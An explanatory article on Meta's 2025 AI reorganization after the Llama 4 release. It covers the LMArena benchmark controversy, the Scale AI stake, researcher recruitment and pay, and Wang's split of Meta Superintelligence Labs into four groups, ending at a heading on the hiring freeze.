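# Meta's AI reorganization after Llama 4: Superintelligence Labs and the FAIR job cuts of 2025

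## Meta's AI teams and the Llama 4 release of April 2025

Between April and October 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reorganized its artificial intelligence work several times. Its Llama 4 models were poorly received in April. In June the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a firm that labels data for training AI systems, and, as Fortune (2025) reported, brought in Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Meta recruited researchers from rivals and, on June 30, put all its AI model, product and research teams into MSL. In August it split the division into four groups and paused hiring. In October it cut about 600 jobs, some of them in FAIR, the research laboratory it had run since 2013. There are two competing interpretations of these events. One is that the overhaul repaired Meta's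 model building. The other is that Meta gave up open fundamental research, meaning published research that seeks general knowledge without aiming at a product. Judging either interpretation requires knowing what FAIR had been and what went wrong with Llama 4.

### FAIR and the GenAI group

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the laboratory in December 2013 as Facebook AI Research (FAIR), now called Fundamental AI Research. Its mission statement, quoted in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025), promised progress "through open research for the benefit of all". In practice, this gave researchers wide freedom to choose their subjects. A researcher who left in 2021 told Goldman that one could pitch a project in robotics, vision or speech recognition to a manager "and just do it". Some of the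 work was still used in Meta's products, for example to tag friends in photographs and detect extremist content.

In 2022 Meta folded FAIR into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Meta looked far behind. FAIR made Meta competitive again in February 2023 by publishing Llama, a large language model. Such a model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write and code. Llama 2 followed in July. Meta released both models with open weights, meaning outsiders could obtain the parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) and run or modify the models themselves. Companies such as OpenAI kept their models' weights private.

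Despite this success, more than half of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper had left within six months, some after an internal fight over computing resources with another Meta group whose rival model the company later dropped. Two of them went on to found the French company Mistral. Meanwhile, Meta had set up a generative AI product group called GenAI, and a team there under Manohar Paluri took over Llama after the second version. In January 2024 Meta consolidated FAIR and GenAI into one larger group, which a former FAIR leader described to Goldman as a "blow". The two teams kept their own names and leaders, so the consolidation seems to have changed reporting lines and priorities more than it merged the teams. GenAI developed Llama 4 under its vice president, Ahmad Al-Dahle.

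Joelle Pineau, a McGill University professor who had directed FAIR since 2023, resigned on April 1, 2025, four days before that release. She wrote that it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work", according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025). She would leave at the end of May after eight years at Meta. LeCun, still Meta's chief AI scientist, took charge of the laboratory while the company looked for a successor.

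Her departure started a public debate about FAIR's condition. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, one of whom said the laboratory was "dying a slow death". Several described years of decline. They said that exploratory work had lost out to products, that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams, and that at least eight leading researchers had left in the past year. LeCun replied by email that this was "most definitely not the death of FAIR" and called it "a new beginning". He argued that FAIR could return to long-term work now that a separate group was responsible for products. That work would be on what he calls advanced machine intelligence, systems that understand the physical world, reason and plan. Pineau also said that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research.

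Neither side was impartial. Some of the critics had left as early as 2021, and LeCun was defending a laboratory he had founded and was now running again. Not all the former staff regretted the change. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR, called the early freedom a "honeymoon period" and said the turn to products was natural. Erik Meijer, whose own team Meta laid off in 2022, thought it would be "great if FAIR disappears" and that companies wanting fundamental research should fund universities. Figures could have settled only the claim about computing power, and Meta declined to comment on how it divided its computers. The accounts agree that FAIR had lost control of Meta's main models well before anyone criticized Llama 4.

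### What Meta released and what it claimed

Zuckerberg had helped raise expectations for Llama 4. On Meta's earnings call in January 2025, he said that Llama 3 had aimed to make open models competitive with closed ones and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On Saturday, April 5, Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. All three use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of the network's many parallel blocks, called experts. In Maverick's expert layers, every token passes through one shared expert and one of 128 others. The computer must hold the entire model in memory, but it produces answers faster and at lower cost because it uses only a small part of the model for each token.

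| Model | Parameters active per token | Total parameters | Experts | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Open weights |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Open weights |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Still in training |

In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), its announcement of the models, Meta called Scout the best model in its class that handles both images and text. It gave Scout a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of 10 million tokens. Meta wrote that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing models) and roughly matched the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. Meta trained Maverick partly to reproduce the outputs of the larger Behemoth. It said that Behemoth,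 though unfinished, outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. The comparison left out some strong competitors, and according to the article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the early Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta also wrote, in half a sentence, that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), and most of the trouble that followed came from this claim.

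### How votes become a rank

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any question and see answers from two unnamed models side by side (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They vote for the better answer, vote for a tie, or mark both as bad, and only then learn the models' names. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

Counting wins would be unfair, since some models face harder opponents than others. The operators therefore fit a statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each AI model a single number for strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B strength *b*, the probability that a voter prefers A is

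P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If models A and B are equally strong, A has a 50% chance of winning a vote, and that chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, giving more weight to rarely shown pairings so that frequent ones do not dominate. The site then rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead means winning just over half.

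Each score has a confidence interval because the votes are a sample. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

This procedure measures how much visitors like the answers of one particular set of weights, so the score does not apply to a model with different weights. A developer who saw Maverick near the top of the table in April 2025 would have expected to download the model that had earned that position, but the downloadable weights were from a different version of Maverick, which voters had not yet judged.

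The experimental version had entered LMArena's rankings in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) drew wide attention to the mismatch, and on April 8 LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's matchups. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference". The model's answers in the published matchups were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the variant fell from second to fifth when LMArena applied a statistical correction for length and formatting. LMArena then added the downloadable Maverick, which ranked 32nd as of April 12.

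Maverick's drop to rank 32 looks worse than it was, because scores in that part of the table differed very little, as The Decoder pointed out. It also noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Voters found Maverick's answers less appealing than those of many other models, but that does not mean 31 models were more capable.

### Other tests of the released models

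Tests that did not depend on visitors' preferences gave mixed results. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several benchmarks into one index, first gave Maverick 49 points and Scout 36, placing Maverick ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind DeepSeek V3, which scored 53. A few days later, the firm began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", which it had previously marked wrong. Scout rose to 43 and Maverick to 50. Because a change in the accepted phrasing alone could add seven points, such scores should be read with caution. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranked the model 15th of the 101 tracked at the time of release.

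The Llama 4 models had a more serious weakness with long documents. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether a model can follow a long narrative, including what each character knows and when. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1%, and Scout, despite its advertised window of 10 million tokens, 15.6%. Meta said in its announcement that it had trained Scout on contexts of 256,000 tokens and relied on generalization beyond that. This explains the weakness only in part, because the 120,000-token test was well within the trained range.

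Coding results were also poor, at least in informal tests. VentureBeat reported one user's test in which Maverick solved 16% of the 225 tasks in the aider polyglot benchmark, well below DeepSeek V3. Al-Dahle blamed such reports on faulty installations at the services hosting the models, which Meta had released "as soon as they were ready". Faulty installations may explain some of the early complaints, but not the gap on the Arena, which its operators traced to a separate model.

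Taken together, these results describe a decent, inexpensive open model that fell short of the lead Zuckerberg had promised.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized the Arena more broadly, with Meta as its most striking example. The researchers assembled records of about 2 million contests among 243 models from 42 providers, and sampled live contests between January and March 2025 to find models running under cover names. They counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, compared with 10 from Google, and another 16 Meta variants on the image leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, and they disclosed this.

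Singh and colleagues' main objection is statistical. A model's measured score reflects its true strength plus some luck in which voters and opponents it draws. A company that tests N variants and publishes only the best result is partly selecting for luck, so its expected score is higher than it would be with a single entry, even if all N variants are equally good. To see the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

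The size of the advantage from testing many variants is disputed. The paper gives two figures from its simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, possibly because it was revised. In its published reply, Arena, which runs the site, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, objected that the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the authors had chosen, and that this width determined the result. The intervals in the Cohere test, which run about 20 points either way, allow a rough check. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which is far less than 100 but enough to matter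 near the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close.

Arena also replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping intervals and so differed only by noise. This is correct, but a company that keeps the higher score is exploiting that noise. Arena argued more persuasively that choosing the variant people prefer is a legitimate use of a benchmark if the 27 variants really differ in quality and not just by luck. It added that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025, counting image models. It promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

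A company with many entries may also have benefited from the extra data, since each contest gives a provider a real user's question. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the Arena's share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena's operators objected that this result might not carry over to human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment also did not establish that Meta had trained on the data it collected.

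In their first response to the paper, which Willison quotes, the operators defended private testing by saying that "we only publish the score for the model they release publicly". That safeguard failed with Maverick, which matters more for Llama 4 than the arithmetic above. The published score belonged to a model that Meta did not release, and the operators' argument about choosing the best variant does not justify that.

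### Three charges and the evidence for each

Critics at the time, and many since, ran several accusations together under the heading of cheating.

The most serious accusation is that Meta trained Llama 4 on the test questions, which would make its benchmark scores meaningless. The accusation comes from an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum. The writer, who claimed to work in the GenAI group, alleged that managers had suggested mixing test sets into the last stage of training to reach their targets. Nobody has verified the writer's identity. *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, published by Neowin, quotes a rumour repeated in the post that Meta's vice president of AI had resigned for the same reason. If the rumour referred to Pineau, it fits poorly with the facts, because she worked in FAIR, outside the group that built Llama 4, and promoted the release that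 weekend. Al-Dahle denied the accusation, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". An anonymous accusation and an executive's denial do not settle much, but no one has produced evidence to support the charge.

Both Meta and the Arena's operators said that Meta had submitted a special variant of Llama 4, but how far Meta meant to deceive remains unclear. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". But Meta had not told readers that the score came from a different model than the one they could download. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who had once worked at Meta, called the results "fake", VentureBeat reported, but added that the actual model available elsewhere was "quite smart".

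The remaining charge is that Meta picked whichever variant did best on each benchmark. Its main support came in January 2026 from LeCun, who was leaving Meta to found a company. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His remarks do not address Al-Dahle's denial, which was about training on test data, though many readers took them as proof that Al-Dahle had lied.

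LeCun's statement is more credible because he was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. But he did not run the Llama 4 team, has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and was leaving on bad terms with the new leadership. He may have been referring only to the Arena variant, which was already known. If he meant that Meta also switched models among the other benchmarks, his is the only testimony, and it cannot be checked because he did not say which version was used for which test.

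Meta could have cleared this up with a full technical report, like its long paper on Llama 3, and developers asked for one within days. The April announcement seems to remain the company's fullest public account of how it built the models, and no post-mortem appears to have followed. Nine months later, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an outside survey with nearly the same title as the announcement, still relied on it for its basic framing.

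### Behemoth and the May reorganization

Meta delayed Behemoth, the model that was supposed to show the company at the frontier, and eventually abandoned it without releasing it. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large AI systems, gives poor performance as the reason, though his account is second-hand. The training run had used 32,000 graphics processors. Part of that work carried over to Maverick, which was trained on Behemoth's outputs, but outside researchers were never able to test Meta's claims about Behemoth itself.

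Meta's first organizational response was mild, with no executive departures or job cuts. In a May 2025 memo seen by Axios (*Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*), chief product officer Chris Cox divided the work between two teams. Connor Hayes would run AI products, including the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The other team, AGI (artificial general intelligence) Foundations, would develop the Llama models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR stayed separate, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations. Cox wrote that he wanted to give each organization "more ownership" and reduce the teams' dependence on one another.

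Under the May memo, Al-Dahle, who had led the Llama 4 release, became co-head of AGI Foundations with Amir Frenkel, and the two were in charge of the next Llama until the end of June. LeCun later said, however, that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved with Llama 4.

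## The Scale AI investment and the recruitment of researchers

Zuckerberg began looking outside Meta for help before Cox sent his May memo. In April 2025, shortly after the Llama 4 release, he messaged Alexandr Wang on WhatsApp to ask if he had time for a call. Zuckerberg recalled that the call lasted about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. The two men told the story in the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Muse Wonder* (2026), and Witman (2026) summarized it for Fortune in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.

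The memo's first principle was "talent density", the idea that building a leading model takes few people, so their individual ability matters most. The second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was unhappy with Llama 4's direction and was ready to rebuild the team. To do that, he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

Zuckerberg blamed himself in another interview, in September 2026. According to 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he called the period after Llama 4 the most frightening moment, because he had believed Meta was on track. He had organized the language model team like the ones behind Instagram's recommendations and Meta's advertising, with hundreds or thousands of people working in parallel. He now thought that training a language model takes a small group working closely together.

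This account credits Zuckerberg and Wang themselves, and the podcast came out on the day Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the new lab's models that Meta calls frontier-class, meaning among the most capable in existence. Statements from 2025 support part of the story. Zuckerberg's staff memo of June 30 described the new effort as small and "talent-dense", and in September, in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he gave much the same reasons for building a new lab. So he held both ideas by that summer. But only the two men's word supports the claim that he got them from Wang, and outsiders know Wang's memo only from their description. Their dates also don't quite match. Wang said the deal took five or six weeks from first call to completion, according to 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Scale announced the deal on June 12, which would put the first call in early May, not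 April.

### What Meta bought

Wang co-founded Scale AI in 2016. The company uses contractors around the world to supply the data that other companies train AI models on, and does not make models itself, as Fortune (2025) noted. For an image system, contractors may outline and name the objects in photographs. For a language model, they typically write good answers to sample questions or rank several answers from best to worst, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Scale's customers included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that Meta was also a customer and had already invested in Scale's previous funding round.

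Most reports put Meta's payment at $14.3 billion, and Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, gives $14.35 billion. The money bought 49% of the company, which implies a value for the whole of

$14.3 billion / 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion.

Investors had valued Scale at $13.8 billion a year earlier. At that price, 49% would have cost about $6.8 billion, so Meta paid some $7.5 billion more. Some of the difference may reflect Scale's fast growth rather than the hiring of Wang. Reuters' *Meta to pay nearly US$15 billion for Scale AI stake* gives revenue of about $870 million for 2024 and an expected $2 billion or more for 2025, citing The Information. The valuation therefore rose no faster than sales were expected to, and nobody outside the negotiations can say how much Meta would have paid for the shares without hiring Wang.

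Scale planned to pass proceeds on to its shareholders, including employees with vested shares. Few of its roughly 1,500 staff were to move to Meta. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive, and Wang kept his seat on the board.

### Why a minority stake

Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so they don't let Meta choose Scale's directors and, through them, run the company, as a takeover would have. Meta told investors that it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. On paper, Scale remained free to serve Meta's rivals and keep their data from Meta. Wang's position complicates this, because he became a senior Meta executive while still helping to oversee Scale.

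The deal's structure also changed Meta's exposure to antitrust law. According to Reuters (2025), US regulators would have had to review a purchase that gave Meta control, but they did not have to review this one. They could still investigate if they thought the deal was designed to avoid review or harmed competition. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) pointed to two parts of the Clayton Act that allow this, Section 7 on mergers and acquisitions and Section 8 on people who hold senior posts at competing companies. In Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships*, David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, said the non-voting stake gave Meta "a lot of protection", though he did not rule out a review. The same article reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted regulators to investigate the deal and block it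 if it broke the law.

Meta's stated reasons for the deal were to deepen its work with Scale on training data and to bring Wang into its superintelligence effort, according to a spokesperson's statement to Axios in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The Information suggested that Meta chose a minority stake to avoid regulators, and Semafor's *Meta takes stake in AI firm in race to catch up* (2025) described the deal as apparently structured for that purpose, but this motive is an inference by journalists. Meta did have good reason to be careful, because a trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp had ended on May 27 and it was still waiting for the ruling.

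Other companies had already made similar deals, hiring from startups without buying them outright. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and colleagues from Inflection, Amazon hired from Adept, and Google brought back Noam Shazeer from Character.AI. Goldman observed that regulators find such deals harder to block because they are not formally acquisitions.

### Scale after the deal

A developer's labelling orders can reveal what it is trying to teach its models, so Scale's business depended on the trust of competing companies. After the deal, according to EMARKETER, customers had to choose between losing a useful supplier and risking indirectly exposing their data to Meta. On June 13, the day after the announcement, Reuters reported that Google had decided to cut ties with Scale, according to InnovationAus' *Meta’s US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships*.

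Scale then turned towards other kinds of customers. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interpreted the choice as a move into AI for businesses. In early December Scale laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which helps leading AI laboratories refine their models. A spokesperson said Scale was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to serve customers better. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, lists Google and OpenAI among the laboratories the team serves. This seems to conflict with the report of Google's exit, unless Google came back or the list is out of date.

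Meta remains a Scale customer, alongside the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of Defense, and Wang is now Scale's chairman, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Scale's last confirmed valuation is the $29 billion implied by Meta's purchase, so no later valuation shows how much the deal cost Scale in lost business. The investment weakened Scale as an independent data supplier, which worked against Meta if it wanted a strong one as well as Wang.

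### The June 30 memo

Meta also approached several startups it did not manage to buy, including Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, turned down an offer for his company, Safe Superintelligence. Meta then hired Daniel Gross, who had run the company with Sutskever, according to ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment*.

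On June 30, Zuckerberg announced MSL in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published in full. MSL would combine the existing teams with a new laboratory, soon known as TBD Lab (for "to be determined"). The laboratory would develop the next generation of models and try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". The aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone", meaning a highly capable assistant for each person.

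Wang became chief AI officer and head of the division. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, joined him to lead AI products and applied research. Friedman was already an investor in Scale and a member of a Meta advisory group. Meta also reportedly put billions of dollars into his venture capital firm. Gross, who does not appear in the memo, joined in July to work with Friedman on products.

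The memo named 11 new researchers and engineers.

| Recruit | Came from | Work the memo credits |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; the o-series models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference, the running of trained models |
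| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Early training of Gemini; reasoning in Gemini 2.5 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3, o4-mini |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for Maya, a voice assistant |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Later-stage training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3; synthetic training data |

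The recruits' experience matched a gap at Meta, which had not yet released a reasoning model, one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all had. Eight of the 11 recruits had credits on such models. These credits tend to overstate individual contributions because large teams built all the models, but they do show that Meta was hiring people who had recently done the work it needed. In July, Zuckerberg made Zhao, one of the recruits, the division's chief scientist.

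The memo promised to continue the Llama line with versions 4.1 and 4.2, and called the new laboratory a "parallel approach". Zuckerberg said he would ask several people from Meta's existing AI teams to join the laboratory.

### What Meta offered researchers

Reports of the pay often confused signing bonuses with total pay packages. A company pays a signing bonus when someone joins. A pay package includes salary, bonuses and shares over several years, and an employee who leaves early usually forfeits any unvested shares. A package worth $100 million over four years is therefore a much smaller commitment than a $100 million signing bonus plus the same salary and shares.

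The best-known figure, signing bonuses of up to $100 million, came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He could have heard about offers to his own staff, but he also had an interest in making Meta look desperate. Press reports gave figures for packages rather than bonuses. The New York Times put Meta's offers to OpenAI and Google employees at between $1 million and $100 million, and Goldman reported seven-to-nine-figure packages for dozens of researchers. Some people refused the offers. One venture capitalist wrote that he knew of three cases in which Meta still lost the candidate to OpenAI or Anthropic.

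The most detailed account of an accepted offer concerns Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. He had worked on models that handle images and text at the Allen Institute for AI and then co-founded a startup called Vercept. He reportedly turned down an offer of about $125 million, then met Zuckerberg and accepted about $250 million over four years. These figures come from press reports, and his case was exceptional, so it does not show what the typical recruit received.

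Jessica Lessin, founder of The Information, asked Zuckerberg in July 2025 whether pay packages of $100 million or $200 million were real. He answered that "a lot of the specifics" were inaccurate but that the market was very hot (Lessin, 2025, *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook*). He did not give a correct figure or deny that packages of that size existed.

### Was it worth the money?

Zuckerberg defended the spending by arguing that pay is small beside the cost of computing. He told Lessin that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres should do whatever it takes to hire the "50 or 70" top researchers who will use them. If Meta gave 70 people Deitke's reported package, it would pay $17.5 billion over four years, or about $4.4 billion a year. Even this unrealistically high bill would equal only about 6% of Meta's 2025 capital spending of $72.2 billion, and about 3%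 of the $130 billion to $145 billion it expects for 2026.

Meta could therefore afford the recruits, but to be worth the price they would have to make its computers more productive by at least as much as they cost, or about 6% in the 2025 example. A few good decisions about how to train a large model could plausibly achieve this. Failure could also cost Meta more than the recruits' pay. Witman reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Wang in late 2025 that if the new model failed, the financial results would be "very, very bad".

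Some critics doubted that a team of highly paid stars would work well together. Fortune (2025) cited a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, published in *Organization Science*, in which results became slightly worse once a team had too many top performers. That small effect among stock analysts is weak evidence about researchers training a single model together. Resentment among Meta's existing researchers seems a more serious risk, since they would be working beside newcomers on far higher pay and many of their colleagues had already left. Zuckerberg's plan to bring some of them into the new laboratory could ease resentment mainly among those he chose.

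Researchers who change jobs for money may do so again, and a few recruits left within weeks. OpenAI adjusted its own pay in response to its losses, which made it easier for researchers to return. Zuckerberg told Lessin that money was not the only attraction. He said recruits wanted as many processors and as few subordinates as possible, and liked the chance to build a new laboratory. He argued that Meta could offer more computing power per researcher than its competitors. If he was right, recruits' loyalty would depend partly on whether Meta kept providing that computing power, and a rival with enough chips could make the same offer.

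Wang was the most disputed appointment. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, wrote that he was "not a computer scientist" and that Meta's many PhD researchers might not accept him. He had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology without a degree and built a company that served AI laboratories, but he had never run such a laboratory. LeCun, whose laboratory now belonged to Wang's division, later put the objection bluntly: "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

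Wang's defenders could point to his experience at Scale. Zuckerberg's memo said Scale had been involved in developing almost all the leading models, and *Meta Befriends Scale AI* credited Wang with expertise in training and evaluating models. That experience would help him judge which data and tests a model needs, but less so which research ideas to pursue. 虎嗅网 reports that Wang has since described his job at Meta as closer to coaching. He said he tries to create conditions in which very good researchers can do their best work, whereas at Scale he had involved himself in the details. On this view, he needed to recruit and keep good scientists more than he needed to be a good scientist himself.

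## The four groups, the hiring freeze and the models that followed

In a memo to staff on August 19, 2025, about two months after joining Meta, Wang split MSL, the division he had been hired to run, into four groups. He wrote that reaching superintelligence meant organizing around "research, product and infra", according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*.

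| Group | Head | Task |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Train Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Do long-term research and supply ideas to TBD Lab |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Turn models and research into products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Run computing clusters, data systems and developer tools |

*What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) quotes the memo, in which Wang described TBD Lab as "a small team focused on training and scaling large models to achieve superintelligence". The lab would handle every stage of training, from initial training on huge amounts of text to later training that teaches a model to reason and give useful answers. It would also explore an "omni model". Wang did not define the term, but Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division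 Again. Now What?*, took it to mean one model for text, images and sound.

FAIR was to become "an innovation engine for MSL", and TBD Lab would build FAIR's ideas into its large training runs. Glover called this a major shift for a laboratory that had worked much like a university department. The Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima republished, wrote that the reorganization left FAIR largely untouched. Both descriptions are reasonable, because FAIR kept its long-term brief but Wang now expected its research to be used in another group's models.

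Friedman's group took in the teams for the assistant, voice, media, trust, embodiment and developer tools. Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, which Cox had created 12 weeks earlier to develop Llama. Its members went to the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups, and Glover noted that the memo did not list TBD Lab as a destination. At least three members announced that they were leaving around August 15, when some of their shares vested.

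Almost everyone senior now reported to Wang, including Friedman, whom Zuckerberg had presented in June as Wang's partner in leading MSL, and LeCun. Glover found no reporting line in the memo for Zhao, the chief scientist, but Goldman's (2025) *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* lists him among those under Wang. Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg, which removed generative AI from Cox's control. Al-Dahle, who had led Llama 4, got no team of his own. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* reports that he and Frenkel moved to "strategic MSL initiatives" under Wang, though Glover says Frenkel was helping to run infrastructure.

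### What the design was meant to fix

Zuckerberg had concluded that Meta put too many people to work on Llama in parallel. The August reorganization let one small group make decisions about the main models and relieved it of most other duties. Notebookcheck, drawing on the New York Times, reported that Meta's leaders wanted faster decisions and less bloat, and called this the last big structural change for a while. Wang conceded that reorganizations are disruptive but argued that this one would bring "more velocity over the long term".

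*Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in September Zuckerberg described TBD Lab as "very flat", compared it to a group science project and said he set its roughly 50 members no deadlines. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025) had earlier cited a person familiar with the matter who said Zuckerberg was pressing the team to move faster and disagreed with Wang about the timeline. Meta dismissed this as "manufactured tension".

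The main risk was that TBD Lab would become a privileged group cut off from the rest of Meta. By June 2026 it had grown to about 100 researchers in a secure part of the Menlo Park headquarters, where Wang and Zuckerberg also had offices. Entry required a special badge, and other employees had occasionally been caught trying to sneak in, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*. Most of the people who best understood what had gone wrong with Llama 4 worked outside the lab. FAIR's researchers were also outside it, and their ideas would reach Meta's main models only if TBD Lab chose to use them.

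Computing power was another source of friction. Zuckerberg had attracted recruits with a generous supply of it, which can't have pleased the FAIR staff who already thought they were getting too little. A former insider told Murphy and colleagues that even some recruits were frustrated at having to compete for computing power they had been promised.

### Three reorganizations or four

The Information called the August plan Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months, and many outlets repeated the figure. ETCentric counted three in three months. Cox's split of the product and model teams in May, the creation of MSL on June 30, and Wang's four groups in August are the three easiest to identify. Glover, Capital Brief, and Murphy and colleagues all use the higher number without listing the four. One way to reach four is to count Wang's new laboratory, which Meta was already setting up in early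 June, separately from the merger of all the AI teams at the end of that month. Staff had noticed the pattern too, and the Meta researcher Mimansa Jaiswal joked on X, "One more reorg and everything will be fixed."

### The hiring freeze

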